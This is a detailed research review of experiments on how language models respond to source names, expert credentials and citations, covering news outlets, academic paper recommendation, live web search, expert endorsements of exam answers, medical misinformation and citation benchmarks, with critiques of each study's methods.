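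For each question, a language model wrote two pieces of evidence that both contained the correct answer. One was attributed to a reputable and authoritative source, the other to an anonymous online post or a private individual. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both stated higher confidence when given the reputable source, but their accuracy and calibration (how closely confidence matches the share of correct answers) did not always improve.

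This is modest support for an effect of the source. The two pieces of evidence are separate texts, so they may differ in wording and detail as well as in source. Confidence also had little room to rise, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's average stated confidence was already 94% with the dataset's ordinary supporting evidence. Both texts contain the correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether a reputable name would lead a model to accept a wrong one.

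### Real newspapers

An invented newspaper tests what a model associates with newspapers in general, but a real one also has a reputation, which the model may have picked up in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. The study did the same with research papers and products from online shops. A source's score is the share of pairings in which the model chose it.

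The larger models clearly preferred some sources to others, and where preferences were strong, different models ranked the sources similarly. The smallest Llama and Qwen models hardly distinguished between sources. Scores were most uneven for news outlets. As in the experiments with invented sources, the models showed stronger preferences when asked directly about the sources than when choosing between stories, and the match between the two rankings varied widely.

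A source name's effect depends partly on how the name is written. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its X handle and 51% under its X URL. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit gaps in how models connect names with organisations.

They also replaced the names with bare credentials. Follower counts gave inconsistent results. Some models favoured sources with more followers and others favoured those with fewer. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured smaller followings when asked directly and larger ones when it chose between stories. The models also treated "K years old" differently from "established in year Y", although the two give the same information. The results with invented accounts were more consistent, with all 13 models tending towards the larger number.

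For a more realistic test, the researchers took 3,855 news events from AllSides, a website that sets left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage side by side. For each event, the models read one article of each kind and picked one. Showing the outlets' names changed the picks substantially, and when the researchers swapped the names between articles, the picks moved with them. The models picked right-leaning articles more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet made little difference.

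Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, looked at the citations in a model's written answer. They collected 1,340 pairs of AllSides articles from 2024, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same event, with about 89 words from each. GPT-4o wrote a question that both could answer. Three human annotators judged a sample of 50 questions, and in 94% of them the majority found the two articles equally relevant. The models under test then answered the questions and cited the articles, and the researchers calculated a *citation preference index*:

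```
CPI = (left citations − right citations)
      / (left citations + right citations) × 100%
```

All five models had a positive index, meaning they cited the left-leaning article more often. The index ranged from 4.97% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 10.64% for the 14-billion-parameter version, and was 9.15% for GPT-4o. An index of 10.64% means that about 55.3% of citations went to the left-leaning article and 44.7% to the right-leaning one. The left-leaning article was therefore cited about 24% more often, although the paper describes the model as 10.64% more likely to cite left-leaning sources.

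Removing the outlets' names cut the index sharply, though a slight lean to the left remained. Swapping the names lowered it by about the same amount again, which nearly reversed the original preference. One would expect this if the name and the text contribute separately. If the text contributes C and the name N, the index is C + N with the true names, C without names and C − N with swapped names, so each step lowers it by N. The result therefore suggests that N is large and C is small.

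The models were also poor at recognising an article's political leaning from its text. GPT-4o classified 63.6% of articles correctly from their text and 99.8% from the outlet's name alone. Standard search methods, which rank documents by their similarity to the question, showed little preference either way. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that models are consistently biased towards the known political leanings of outlets, and that the strength of this bias varies with the model's family and size.

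It is less clear that these experiments measure authority. A model might favour an outlet for its politics or because training text describes it as reliable, and politics and reputation may be correlated among the outlets on AllSides. If so, swapping names between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets changes both. Citation is also a weak sign of belief, because an answer can cite an article just to report what one side claims.

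### Journals, authors and citation counts

When Khan and colleagues attached the names of journals and conferences to equivalent papers, the models' preferences depended on the subject. Models chose papers labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time in health and medicine, but 19% of the time in computer vision. Much of this seems sensible, because a medical journal's name is weak evidence of the quality of a computer vision paper. Oddly, though, the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* ranked above WMT, a machine translation conference, for papers on computational linguistics. When the researchers replaced the names with each venue's h5-index, a measure of how often others cite its recent papers, all the models favoured higher values.

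*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) changed several such signals at once. The researchers wrote 250 queries on 25 computer science topics and matched each query with ten real papers. The model was given each paper's title, abstract, year, venue and citation count, along with the authors' names, affiliations and h-indices (an author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each). It was asked to recommend the paper that best addressed the query. The researchers kept the titles and abstracts fixed and either swapped the other details between high-standing and low-standing papers or inflated those of middling papers.

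| Model | Recommendation changed after swap | Recommendation changed after inflation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% |

The swap changed 39.2% of recommendations and the inflation changed 21.7%. These rates are averages across three sets of instructions, two of which told the model to disregard prestige. With neutral instructions, the swap changed 44.2% of recommendations.

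Jinadu and colleagues count every changed recommendation as an effect of the altered details. But they ran the models with the providers' default settings, which normally involve some random sampling, so a model could recommend a different paper even if nothing had changed. The headline rates don't correct for this. For example, inflation changed 12.4% of GPT-5.4's recommendations, but the model chose the inflated papers slightly less often than chance would predict. Across all eight models, the inflated papers received 27.1% of recommendations, against 25.6% expected by chance. The researchers put more weight on the direction of the changes, 68.2% of which went to a paper with a higher authority score. After the swap, only 40.9% did, which they attribute to the swap scattering prestige across the list.

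The totals are better evidence. With the true details, high-standing papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the recommendations. After the swap, the same papers received 32.5%. Random variation between runs would change individual recommendations, but it wouldn't lower one group's share by about 20 percentage points. The signs of standing clearly matter, though probably less than the 39.2% suggests.

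A separate pilot with 15,000 runs on three small models estimated the weight of each signal. Venue prestige had the largest weight (0.35), followed by the authors' median h-index (0.29), the highest h-index among them (0.19), the citation count (0.14) and the authors' affiliations (0.03). The low weight for affiliations is compatible with the preference for institutions among invented sources, because an author's university is a weaker claim to authority than an agency's name over a table, and here it competed with four other signals. The strong effect of venue doesn't appear in every task. A 2026 benchmark that attached citations to single claims found no effect of venue prestige.

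With neutral instructions, only 31.6% of the models' justifications mentioned anything to do with authority, which is another reason not to rely on a model's own account of why it chose a paper. Recommending a paper is different from accepting its conclusions, and a user might reasonably want a well-regarded paper. The researchers call the effect a bias because their queries asked only for the paper that best addressed the question.

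### Sources in live search

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the documents, but Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, let 12 models search the web. They used 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and scholarly papers. Each search returned up to ten results, each with a title, some text and a web address, and the model selected the ones that suited the request. The researchers treated the website's domain as the source.

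Real websites offer different items, so a model might choose one site's items more often because they are better. To control for this, the researchers had another language model check which of the user's requirements each item met, without seeing the source. They then compared items from different sites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position. Their *preference score* estimates how much more often a model selects a site's items than those of an average site.

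Every model preferred some sites and avoided others in all three areas. Among the four most frequent sites in each area, 110 of 144 model-site pairs showed a significant preference for or against the site, with a median of 15 points for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones. The models mostly agreed on which sites they preferred and avoided. All 12 preferred Walmart and ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. In scholarly search, most models agreed on 17 sites and preferred 14 of them.

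The researchers then tested whether the source could outweigh the quality of the item, which the experiment with identical tables could not show. They used pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other. They measured how often the model selected the worse item in the cases where it selected exactly one of the two. The median was 68% when the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, 2% when the sites were swapped, and 19% when both sites were neutral.

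Only part of this difference comes from the name. A preferred site may write fuller descriptions, or its items may have advantages that the list of requirements doesn't cover. When Song and colleagues hid the web addresses and source names, the preferences weakened but didn't disappear. When they changed only the labels on the same items, every model selected items more often under a preferred site's name than under an avoided site's name, in all three areas. The name therefore has an effect of its own, but the 68% doesn't measure that effect alone.

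Newer models are not consistently less sensitive to sources. Song and colleagues found stronger source preferences in the newer Qwen and Llama models. Jinadu and colleagues found the weakest effects in three recent commercial models, but they compared these with much smaller open models, so the difference could be due to size or training as much as to age.

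## Do expert credentials attached to a wrong answer pull a model towards it?

Expert credentials pull a model strongly towards a wrong answer when the expert names an answer to an exam question and the model has nothing else to go on. *Trust Me, I'm an Expert* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), since retitled *Who Endorsed It?*, tested this with experts of different ranks. In a much larger medical study, adding an expert's confirmation to false health claims had only a slight effect. Neither study used retrieved documents.

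### Four ranks of endorser

The experiment uses multiple-choice questions from four datasets: algebra problems (AQuA-RAT), law exams (LEXam) and two sets based on medical exams (MedMCQA and MedQA). The model answers each question alone, then with a person endorsing the correct option, then with the same person endorsing a wrong one. The person holds one of four ranks. In medicine, the prompts look roughly like this (the question and the wording are invented, but the ranks are the real ones):

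```
A tired patient has a very low ferritin level.
Which deficiency is most likely?
A. Iron   B. Vitamin B12   C. Folate   D. Vitamin D

Rank 1: A first-year medical student says the answer is B.
Rank 2: A third-year medical student says the answer is B.
Rank 3: A chief medical resident says the answer is B.
Rank 4: A board-certified physician says the answer is B.
```

The correct answer is A. In mathematics, the ranks are high-school student, undergraduate, graduate student and professor. In law, they are undergraduate law student, third-year law student, law clerk and senior legal counsel. The endorser gives no reasons, so the four prompts differ only in the credential.

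The 11 models are open and have up to 32 billion parameters. The paper classes five of them as reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

### Right and wrong endorsements compared

The paper reports results for each model. The table below averages them over the 11 models and shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with when the models see only the question.

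| Dataset (accuracy alone) | Endorsed answer | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AQuA-RAT (27.7%) | Right | +24.9 | +19.7 | +31.6 | +44.0 |
| | Wrong | −1.5 | −2.1 | −5.8 | −11.1 |
| LEXam (35.2%) | Right | +30.2 | +35.2 | +35.8 | +44.7 |
| | Wrong | −3.6 | −6.9 | −13.5 | −21.2 |
| MedMCQA (45.0%) | Right | +9.8 | +16.2 | +24.8 | +48.2 |
| | Wrong | −1.0 | −3.9 | −9.5 | −20.0 |
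| MedQA (46.3%) | Right | +8.5 | +15.8 | +22.4 | +48.2 |
| | Wrong | +2.8 | −0.6 | −5.2 | −19.8 |

The pull towards a wrong answer grows with the expert's rank in almost every case. In medicine, most of it comes with the last step, from chief resident to board-certified physician. A chief resident is already a doctor, so the models seem to respond more to the title than to any sensible estimate of how often each person would be right.

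On average, correct endorsements help more than wrong ones hurt. This is partly because a model that is right 46% of the time has 54 points to gain and only 46 to lose. But on MedQA, the physician's correct endorsement gains about 90% of the available points, while the wrong one removes about 43% of the correct answers. The models are therefore less likely to follow the physician when the physician is wrong.

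Whether this deference is a fault depends on how often the endorser is right. With a physician's endorsement, average accuracy on MedQA is about 94.5% if the physician is right and 26.5% if not. Suppose the physician is right a share r of the time, and no more often on easy questions than on hard ones:

```
accuracy with endorsement = r × 94.5% + (1 − r) × 26.5%

break-even with 46.3%:  r = (46.3 − 26.5) / (94.5 − 26.5) ≈ 0.29
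```

A physician who is right more than about 29% of the time would raise the average model's score. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the strongest model on MedQA, the threshold is about 57%. Most real physicians would presumably exceed both thresholds on exam questions. Deference is dangerous when someone falsely claims to be a physician, or when the model is more accurate than the person it defers to.

### Differences between models

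The averages hide large differences. This table shows each model's accuracy on MedQA, calculated from the published changes.

| Model | Alone | Student endorses wrong answer | Physician endorses wrong answer | Physician endorses right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 69.5% | 68.2% | 31.6% | 98.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 62.8% | 64.1% | 38.5% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62.3% | 64.7% | 39.8% | 89.6% |
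| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 54.3% | 52.4% | 18.7% | 92.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 52.9% | 43.4% | 8.2% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.3% | 70.4% | 46.0% | 91.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 43.0% | 45.1% | 19.5% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% | 35.5% | 26.8% | 93.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 27.7% | 20.3% | 9.2% | 95.6% |
| Phi-4 | 27.2% | 27.7% | 44.5% | 94.6% |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 25.7% | 47.7% | 8.3% | 99.3% |

Mistral almost always gave the physician's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Phi-4-Reasoning ignored the first-year student but gave up more than half of its correct answers when the physician's answer was wrong.

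Oddly, Qwen2.5 gained 18 points when a student endorsed a wrong answer, and Phi-4 gained 17 when a physician did. A wrong suggestion can't reveal the right answer, so something else about the longer prompt must have helped, perhaps by eliciting replies in a form that could be scored. The design has no neutral control, such as a physician who is mentioned but offers no opinion. Wan and colleagues used "Thanks for reading!" as a neutral control in their experiment.

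The scores without an endorsement are also suspiciously low. Phi-4 scored 18.1% on AQuA-RAT, where guessing among the five options would give 20%. Olmo's reasoning version did worse than the ordinary version on all four datasets. Perhaps the set-up cut off the models' working or missed some of their answers. This possibility weakens the paper's conclusion that reasoning models are about as susceptible as the others, because the reasoning models may not have been able to reason properly.

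It also weakens the claim that mathematics is the most susceptible field. That claim rests on mathematics having the lowest *robustness rate*, the share of answers that stay the same after the endorsement. But an unstable model also changes its answers for reasons other than the endorsement. After a high-school student endorsed a wrong answer, Phi-4 kept only 15.4% of its algebra answers, yet its accuracy rose by 14 points. Mathematics lost less accuracy than any other field.

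Comparing right and wrong endorsements from the same person avoids most of these problems, because both prompts contain an endorser. On MedQA, the average accuracy gap between the two is about 6 points for a first-year student, 16 for a third-year student, 28 for a chief resident and 68 for a physician. I find this the paper's most convincing evidence that the credential itself matters.

### Confidence in the wrong answer

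Mammen and colleagues measure confidence by *entropy*, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one output and high when it spreads probability widely. On MedQA, a physician's endorsement of a wrong answer lowered entropy in ten of the 11 models, by 0.28 on average. A first-year student's endorsement of a wrong answer lowered it by 0.10, and a physician's endorsement of a correct answer lowered it by 0.59.

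All five reasoning models became less certain when the student endorsed a wrong answer, and four of them became more certain when the physician did. The paper concludes that high-ranking endorsers make models more confident in their errors. But the published figure covers all of a model's outputs, including the answers that stayed correct, so it shows greater confidence overall and is only indirect evidence of greater confidence in errors. Phi-4's entropy fell by 0.63 after the student's wrong endorsement even though 89% of its answers didn't change, so merely adding an endorsement seems to have made it more certain.

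The researchers also list as limits that the models are small and that every endorsement only states the answer. In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, a follow-up on medical questions, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) look for the source of this behaviour inside the models.

### False advice in a discharge note

The medical study is *Mapping the Susceptibility of Large Language Models to Medical Misinformation*, which Omar, Sorin and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. It tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts. (Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie*, from the researchers' own institution, gives nine models and over a million prompts.)

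The false claims came in three kinds of document, as HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* describes:

- real hospital discharge notes, into each of which the team inserted one false recommendation
- conversations from public forums and social media
- 300 simulated cases that physicians had checked

Each claim appeared once in neutral wording and ten more times with a different logical fallacy supporting it. The fallacies included personal attacks, circular reasoning, appeals to popularity and authority, the slippery slope, and the assumption that whatever follows an event was caused by it. The neutral prompt asked the model to identify misinformation or fabricated content in the text, according to Science-Based Medicine, a website that scrutinises health claims. The researchers recorded whether the model accepted the claim and whether it spotted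 the fallacy.

Most of the fallacies made models more sceptical or made no difference. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* reports that an appeal to popularity ("everyone believes this") lowered acceptance by almost 20 points. Only the appeal to authority, in phrases such as "A senior clinician with extensive experience confirms", and the slippery slope raised it. Models accepted 34.6% of false claims with an appeal to authority and 33.9% with a slippery slope. Medical Brief describes both as making the models only slightly more gullible.

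This is the study's cleanest evidence on authority cues, because the claim stays the same and only its support changes. The effect is much smaller than in Mammen and colleagues' experiment. One possible explanation, which the study doesn't test, is that genuine medical writing often appeals to senior clinicians, while "everyone believes this" is typical of writing that promotes quack remedies, so a model would learn from its training text to accept the first and distrust the second.

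News coverage focused on a bigger number, reporting that models failed to challenge about 46% of false claims in clinical language but only about 9% in casual language (Particle.news, *Lancet Study Finds Popular Chatbots Endorse Harmful Medical Myths When Phrased Clinically*). That article says the misinformation was the same in both cases, but HealthExec's account of the design suggests it differed, because the discharge notes contain recommendations the team made up and the forum posts contain myths already in circulation. The falsehoods that models accepted included cold milk as a treatment for oesophageal bleeding and rectal garlic for immune support.

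At least three things besides the physician's voice could explain the 37-point difference. Popular myths have often been debunked online, so a model may have learned from its training data that they are false. A discharge note surrounds its one false line with accurate text about a real patient. A hospital's advice to one patient can also sensibly depart from general practice, so there is some reason to accept an unusual recommendation on the assumption that the doctor knew something the note leaves out. A fairer comparison would put the same false recommendation in both a discharge note and a forum post.

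Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, told HealthExec that how a claim is written matters more to these models than whether it is correct. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* also cites the study as evidence that false claims get less scrutiny when they are written in clinical language. The difference between document types fits this view but doesn't establish it.

Larger models tended to accept fewer false claims, but *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* notes exceptions and attributes them to differences in safety training and alignment. The effect of size is another reason not to extend Mammen and colleagues' figures to the largest commercial systems.

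### Where the expert appears in the input

These two studies and a search assistant put the expert in different places. The table uses the ferritin question again, with invented wording.

| Case | What the model reads | What the expert's word competes with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsement in the prompt | "A board-certified physician says the answer is B." | The model's parametric knowledge |
| False line in a clinical note | "Low ferritin. Start vitamin B12 and recheck in six weeks." | Parametric knowledge and the rest of the note |
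| Expert quoted in a retrieved article | "Low ferritin usually means a B12 deficiency," says Dr Alan Reeve, a haematologist. | Parametric knowledge and other retrieved passages |

In the first case, the endorsement is part of the request. The model may infer that the user believes the physician, and go along with the user. Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*, and Joswin and colleagues apply the term to the effect of the endorser's rank. *Authority Bias in Language Models*, a September 2026 paper, argues that deferring to a source is different from agreeing with a user. A test could separate the two by having the user say they doubt the physician.

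If the user's apparent belief is part of the effect, the effect should shrink when the same physician appears in a retrieved document. The preference for user-supplied information that Li and colleagues reported is consistent with this prediction. The endorsement also names an option that the model can repeat, whereas with an article the model has to work out which answer the expert's remark supports.

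The second case is close to retrieval in a hospital, where an assistant that looks up and summarises a patient's record would read the same kind of note. The 46% failure rate is therefore a direct reason for concern about that use. It applies less to web search, where the false page might appear alongside several accurate ones and the model can't assume that a clinician wrote it.

In the third case, the reader must also trust the writer of the article, who reports what the haematologist said and may have invented the quotation or the haematologist. A careful reader would therefore give the credential less weight. Models may not, but neither study tests this, because both present the expert's view directly.

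Some experiments put an expert in or near the passage. The closest is the medical study's appeal to authority, in which a senior clinician's confirmation accompanies the claim, but no other document disputes it. Academic titles had little effect in Schuster and colleagues' tables, but the facts there were outside any professor's field. Aggarwal and colleagues measured how added quotations affected a source's visibility, not whether models believed it.

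The small effects in the first two of these studies suggest that a quoted expert would sway a model much less than the 68-point gap on MedQA implies. Uncertainty may explain part of the difference, since a model that barely knows the answer is easier to sway. It can't explain all of it, because Phi-4-Reasoning answered 69.5% of MedQA questions correctly, and its accuracy still fell 38 points when a wrong answer was attributed to a physician.

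A direct test would take pairs of opposing passages like those in ConflictingQA, insert the same quotation into one of them, and vary only the speaker's credential, for example from hospital porter to haematologist. It would also need a high-ranking speaker from an unrelated field, such as a professor of law, to show whether models respond to relevant expertise or just to rank. No published experiment seems to have done this.

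## Does a citation make a model misjudge a claim?

In the two main tests of this question, models misjudged claims more often when the claims came with a citation, but probably for different reasons. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies*, found that models repeated more false claims when the claims carried the name of a well-known institution. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, also tested true claims and found that models made more mistakes about those too when they came with a citation. Deference to the source can't explain the mistakes about true claims, because a model that rejects a true claim is disagreeing with the source cited for it.

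Both studies show the model one claim at a time, with no opposing passage.

### False claims with famous names

Mao and colleagues' dataset, FalseCite, contains about 82,000 false claims. About 47,000 come from FEVER, a collection of short statements about popular culture, politics and history, each labelled true or false. The other 35,000 come from the science questions in SciQ, which each have three wrong answers. The researchers turned each wrong answer into a statement of the form "the answer to [question] is [wrong answer]".

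The citations combine 29 source names with 12 stock phrases, such as "Results from … demonstrate that". The names include *Nature*, the World Health Organization, the *Wall Street Journal* and PopCulture.com. None gives an author, title or year, so the citations are more like attributions than scholarly references.

Each claim appeared either alone, with a random citation, or with the citation that a text-similarity model scored as closest to it. The matching was rough. For example, the closest source for the claim that Led Zeppelin were only a baseball team was the *Wall Street Journal*. GPT-4.1 then graded replies from three models, and the table shows the share it marked as hallucinated, meaning they contained false material.

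| Model | No citation | Random citation | Matched citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-7B | 62.45% | 77.91% | 70.83% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.56% | 53.28% | 45.82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.97% | 63.62% | 61.00% |

The rate rose in every model, and it rose most, by almost 40 points, in GPT-4o-mini, which had the lowest rate without citations. The paper's introduction describes the effect as strongest in smaller models, but these figures show the reverse. GPT-4.1 marked up to 14% of Mistral's replies "unsure". Excluding those replies would make Mistral's rise larger, from 36.8% without a citation to 61.9% with a random one.

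Some of the printed replies are clear failures. Given only the claim that a Canadian filmmaker created Darth Vader, GPT-4o-mini replied that the creator was George Lucas, an American. When the claim opened with "Analysts from Associated Press conclude that", the model described Lucas as Canadian.

Other replies are harder to interpret because the printed prompts contain only the statement and no question, so a model may take its task to be restating or expanding the text. When the Darth Vader claim cited the *Wall Street Journal*, GPT-4o-mini repeated it as something the newspaper had reported. This is weaker than asserting the claim, but it still counted as a hallucination. Some of the rise may therefore come from models paraphrasing what they took to be a news report.

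All three models had more replies marked as hallucinated with random citations than with matched ones. But if models defer to expertise, a source from the right field should mislead them more. The grader could have created part of the gap. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to judge the claim and not the citation, but they report that it still marked a reply as hallucinated when the citation was completely implausible. Random pairing produces more of these implausible citations.

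GPT-4.1 also made the opposite mistake, accepting a reply that cited the *Wall Street Journal* for the claim that the Golden State Warriors play only in California, although the team also plays away games. On HaluEval, a separate test of spotting hallucinations, it was right 75.2% of the time. The rise in GPT-4o-mini is probably too large for grading errors alone to explain, but they could easily explain the gap between random and matched citations.

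FalseCite contains no true claims, so it can't show what a citation does to a claim that the model should accept.

### Adding true claims and real citations

Khurana and colleagues filled this gap by independently varying whether the claim is true and whether the citation refers to a real publication. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, shares its name with an unrelated 2026 benchmark.

The 110,282 claims cover four domains:

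- 30,000 legal claims from CaseHOLD, a dataset of court rulings
- 30,000 medical claims from the exam questions in MedMCQA
- 27,358 science claims from SciQ
- 22,924 general-knowledge claims from FEVER

Each claim appears once with a real citation and once with a fabricated one, for a total of 220,564 prompts. Each claim also appears without a citation as a baseline. A citation consists of an author, a venue (a journal or other outlet) and a year. To give an invented example, a true claim with a fabricated citation might read: "According to Moreno et al. (*Annals of Plant Research*, 2011), the answer to 'Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?' is carbon dioxide." The false version would end in "nitrogen".

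The researchers wrote 40 templates that put the citation at the start, in the middle, at the end or in a footnote. They ran three small open models on the full set of prompts and four others on a balanced subset of 15,000. Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, graded every reply as hallucinated or not. The error rate is the share of replies, excluding refusals, that it graded as hallucinated.

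The table gives the error rates on the subset. The last column shows what a fabricated citation did to errors on false claims.

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation | Published rise (points) | False claim, no citation | Errors on false claims with a fabricated citation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.83% | 43.76% | 22.29 | 39.89% | Fewer |
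| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.63% | 37.27% | 19.64 | 21.01% | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.13% | 47.11% | 14.98 | 17.00% | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.53% | 22.73% | 10.20 | 11.21% | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.89% | 40.63% | 3.81 | 21.51% | More |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.00% | 24.14% | 3.66 | 42.24% | More |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.04% | 16.28% | 3.23 | 19.40% | No clear change |

For Llama, Phi and Gemma 3, the reported rise is smaller than the difference between the two rates beside it, by up to one percentage point. These are the models that ran on the full set, so the paper may have mixed baselines from the two samples. The discrepancy doesn't change the direction of any result.

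On true claims, every model made more errors when the citation was fabricated. On false claims, fabricated citations reduced errors by 6.52 points in Claude and 13.85 in Llama, with GPT in between, but increased them by up to 4.57 points in the two Gemma models and Phi.

### Is a true claim with a fabricated citation always the worst case?

Khurana and colleagues state that every model they tested had its highest error rate on true claims with fabricated citations. This is wrong for two of the seven models, according to their own figures. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24.14% of true claims with fabricated citations, but on 42.24% of false claims with no citation. For DeepSeek V3.2, the rates were 16.28% and 19.40%.

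The statement still doesn't hold when the comparison includes only prompts with citations. Citations made Gemma 3 worse on false claims and had little effect on DeepSeek's performance, so both models still did worse on false claims than on true ones.

The researchers may have meant that the citation caused the largest *rise* on true claims, but that is also wrong for at least one model. The rise of 4.57 points on false claims comes from a run on the full dataset, so it must be from Gemma 3 or Phi, and both rose by less than four points on true claims. The statement is correct for Llama, GPT, Claude and Gemma 4 31B, in which the effect on true claims is large.

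### Deference or suspicion

Khurana and colleagues describe the errors on true claims as models denying correct facts under "authority pressure". But a citation attached to a true claim supports that claim, so a model that defers to citations would accept it more readily and make fewer errors. Such a model would make more errors only on false claims, as in FalseCite.

The two kinds of claim therefore make it possible to separate three ways in which a citation might affect a model:

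| Effect of the citation | Errors on true claims | Errors on false claims | Models with this pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deference: the model accepts more claims | Fewer | More | None |
| Suspicion: the model rejects more claims | More | Fewer | Llama 3.1 8B, GPT 5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Distraction: the model judges less accurately | More | More | Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 4 31B, Phi-4 Mini |

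DeepSeek falls between suspicion and distraction, with slightly more errors on true claims and no clear change on false ones.

A little arithmetic shows how much of a change is suspicion and how much is lost accuracy. Assume that an error on a true claim means rejecting it and an error on a false claim means accepting it:

```
extra suspicion = (rise on true claims − rise on false claims) / 2
lost accuracy   = (rise on true claims + rise on false claims) / 2

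Claude Haiku 4.5:
  extra suspicion = (14.98 + 6.52) / 2 = 10.8 points
  lost accuracy   = (14.98 − 6.52) / 2 =  4.2 points

Llama 3.1 8B:
  extra suspicion = (22.29 + 13.85) / 2 = 18.1 points
  lost accuracy   = (22.29 − 13.85) / 2 =  4.2 points
```

In both models, citations increase the rejection of claims much more than they reduce accuracy. The paper's headline finding, that any citation raises the average error rate in every model, is correct but describes only the smaller effect.

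A model could reasonably be suspicious of some of these prompts, because half of the citations came from a different field than the claim. A legal claim might cite a medical journal, for example. On legal claims, mismatched citations caused more errors than matching ones in all seven models, and the difference was significant in five. DeepSeek misjudged 6.99% of legal claims with legal citations and 35.69% of the same claims with citations from other fields. If models trusted any scholarly reference, the matching citations should have caused at least as many errors.

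A bad citation is still a poor reason to reject a claim that the model can otherwise recognize as true. A careful reader would confirm the fact and question the reference. In general knowledge, where the claims are mostly simple facts, Llama gave wrong replies to 77.92% of true claims with fabricated citations, Claude to 77.39% and GPT to 68.90%.

### What the grader counted as an error

The suspicion account depends on what the wrong replies contained, which a yes-or-no grade doesn't record. A reply to a true claim could count as hallucinated because the model rejected the claim, or because it questioned the citation and gave no verdict on the claim. Or the model may have accepted the claim and then described the made-up study as if it existed, which would be a form of deference.

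If models were mainly elaborating on made-up studies, errors should have risen on false claims as well as true ones. Errors on false claims fell in Llama, GPT and Claude, so suspicion fits their results best. In the Gemma models and Phi, errors rose on both true and false claims, which elaboration explains as well as distraction does.

The grader, Qwen3-8B, is a small model that couldn't look up whether a source existed. It was given the correct label for each claim and details of the source, which makes its task much easier than GPT-4.1's in FalseCite. Two people also annotated 1,500 replies and agreed with each other 90.7% of the time. The paper presents this as a validation of the grader, but it shows only that the task is clear, not how often Qwen3-8B agreed with the annotators.

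The benchmark also has no neutral control, so some of the lost accuracy could come from having any extra material in the sentence.

### Real citations that don't support the claim

Real citations raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by 2.77 points in DeepSeek and by as much as 15.57 in GPT. The rise in GPT was about four-fifths as large as the rise that fabricated citations caused. Khurana and colleagues conclude that the presence of a citation is a problem in itself, whether or not the citation is fabricated.

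However, "real" means only that the publication exists, so a "real" citation can still be false if the publication is unrelated to the claim. The general-knowledge claims had no scholarly references, so the researchers reused authors, venues and years from the science, medicine and law citations. A true statement about a pop group might therefore cite a real paper on cell biology. In the other domains, half of the citations also come from a different field, and the researchers don't claim that the rest support the statements they accompany.

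The borrowed references don't affect the very high error rates in general knowledge, because those come from the fabricated citations. They do weaken the comparison between real and fabricated citations, because in most cases neither kind supports the claim. The benchmark has no condition in which a true claim cites a paper that establishes it, which is the case that matters most for a well-built search assistant.

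The models may not have been able to tell the two kinds apart anyway. A surname, a journal and a year are rarely enough to identify a paper without its title. Models also have an unreliable memory for references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 10.2% to 98.4% of the biomedical references models gave without web search were fabricated, depending on the model. Producing a reference is harder than recognising one, so this evidence is indirect, but it makes it unlikely that the small models in the benchmark were checking citations against memory.

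### Prestige, names and format

Khurana and colleagues sorted 480 venues into four tiers of prestige. Error rates differed by 0.53 to 3.68 points between tiers, but they did not rise or fall steadily with prestige in any model. Author surnames from seven regions made a difference of at most 1.9 points in the models that ran on the full set. Older citations were more disruptive than recent ones, by two points or less.

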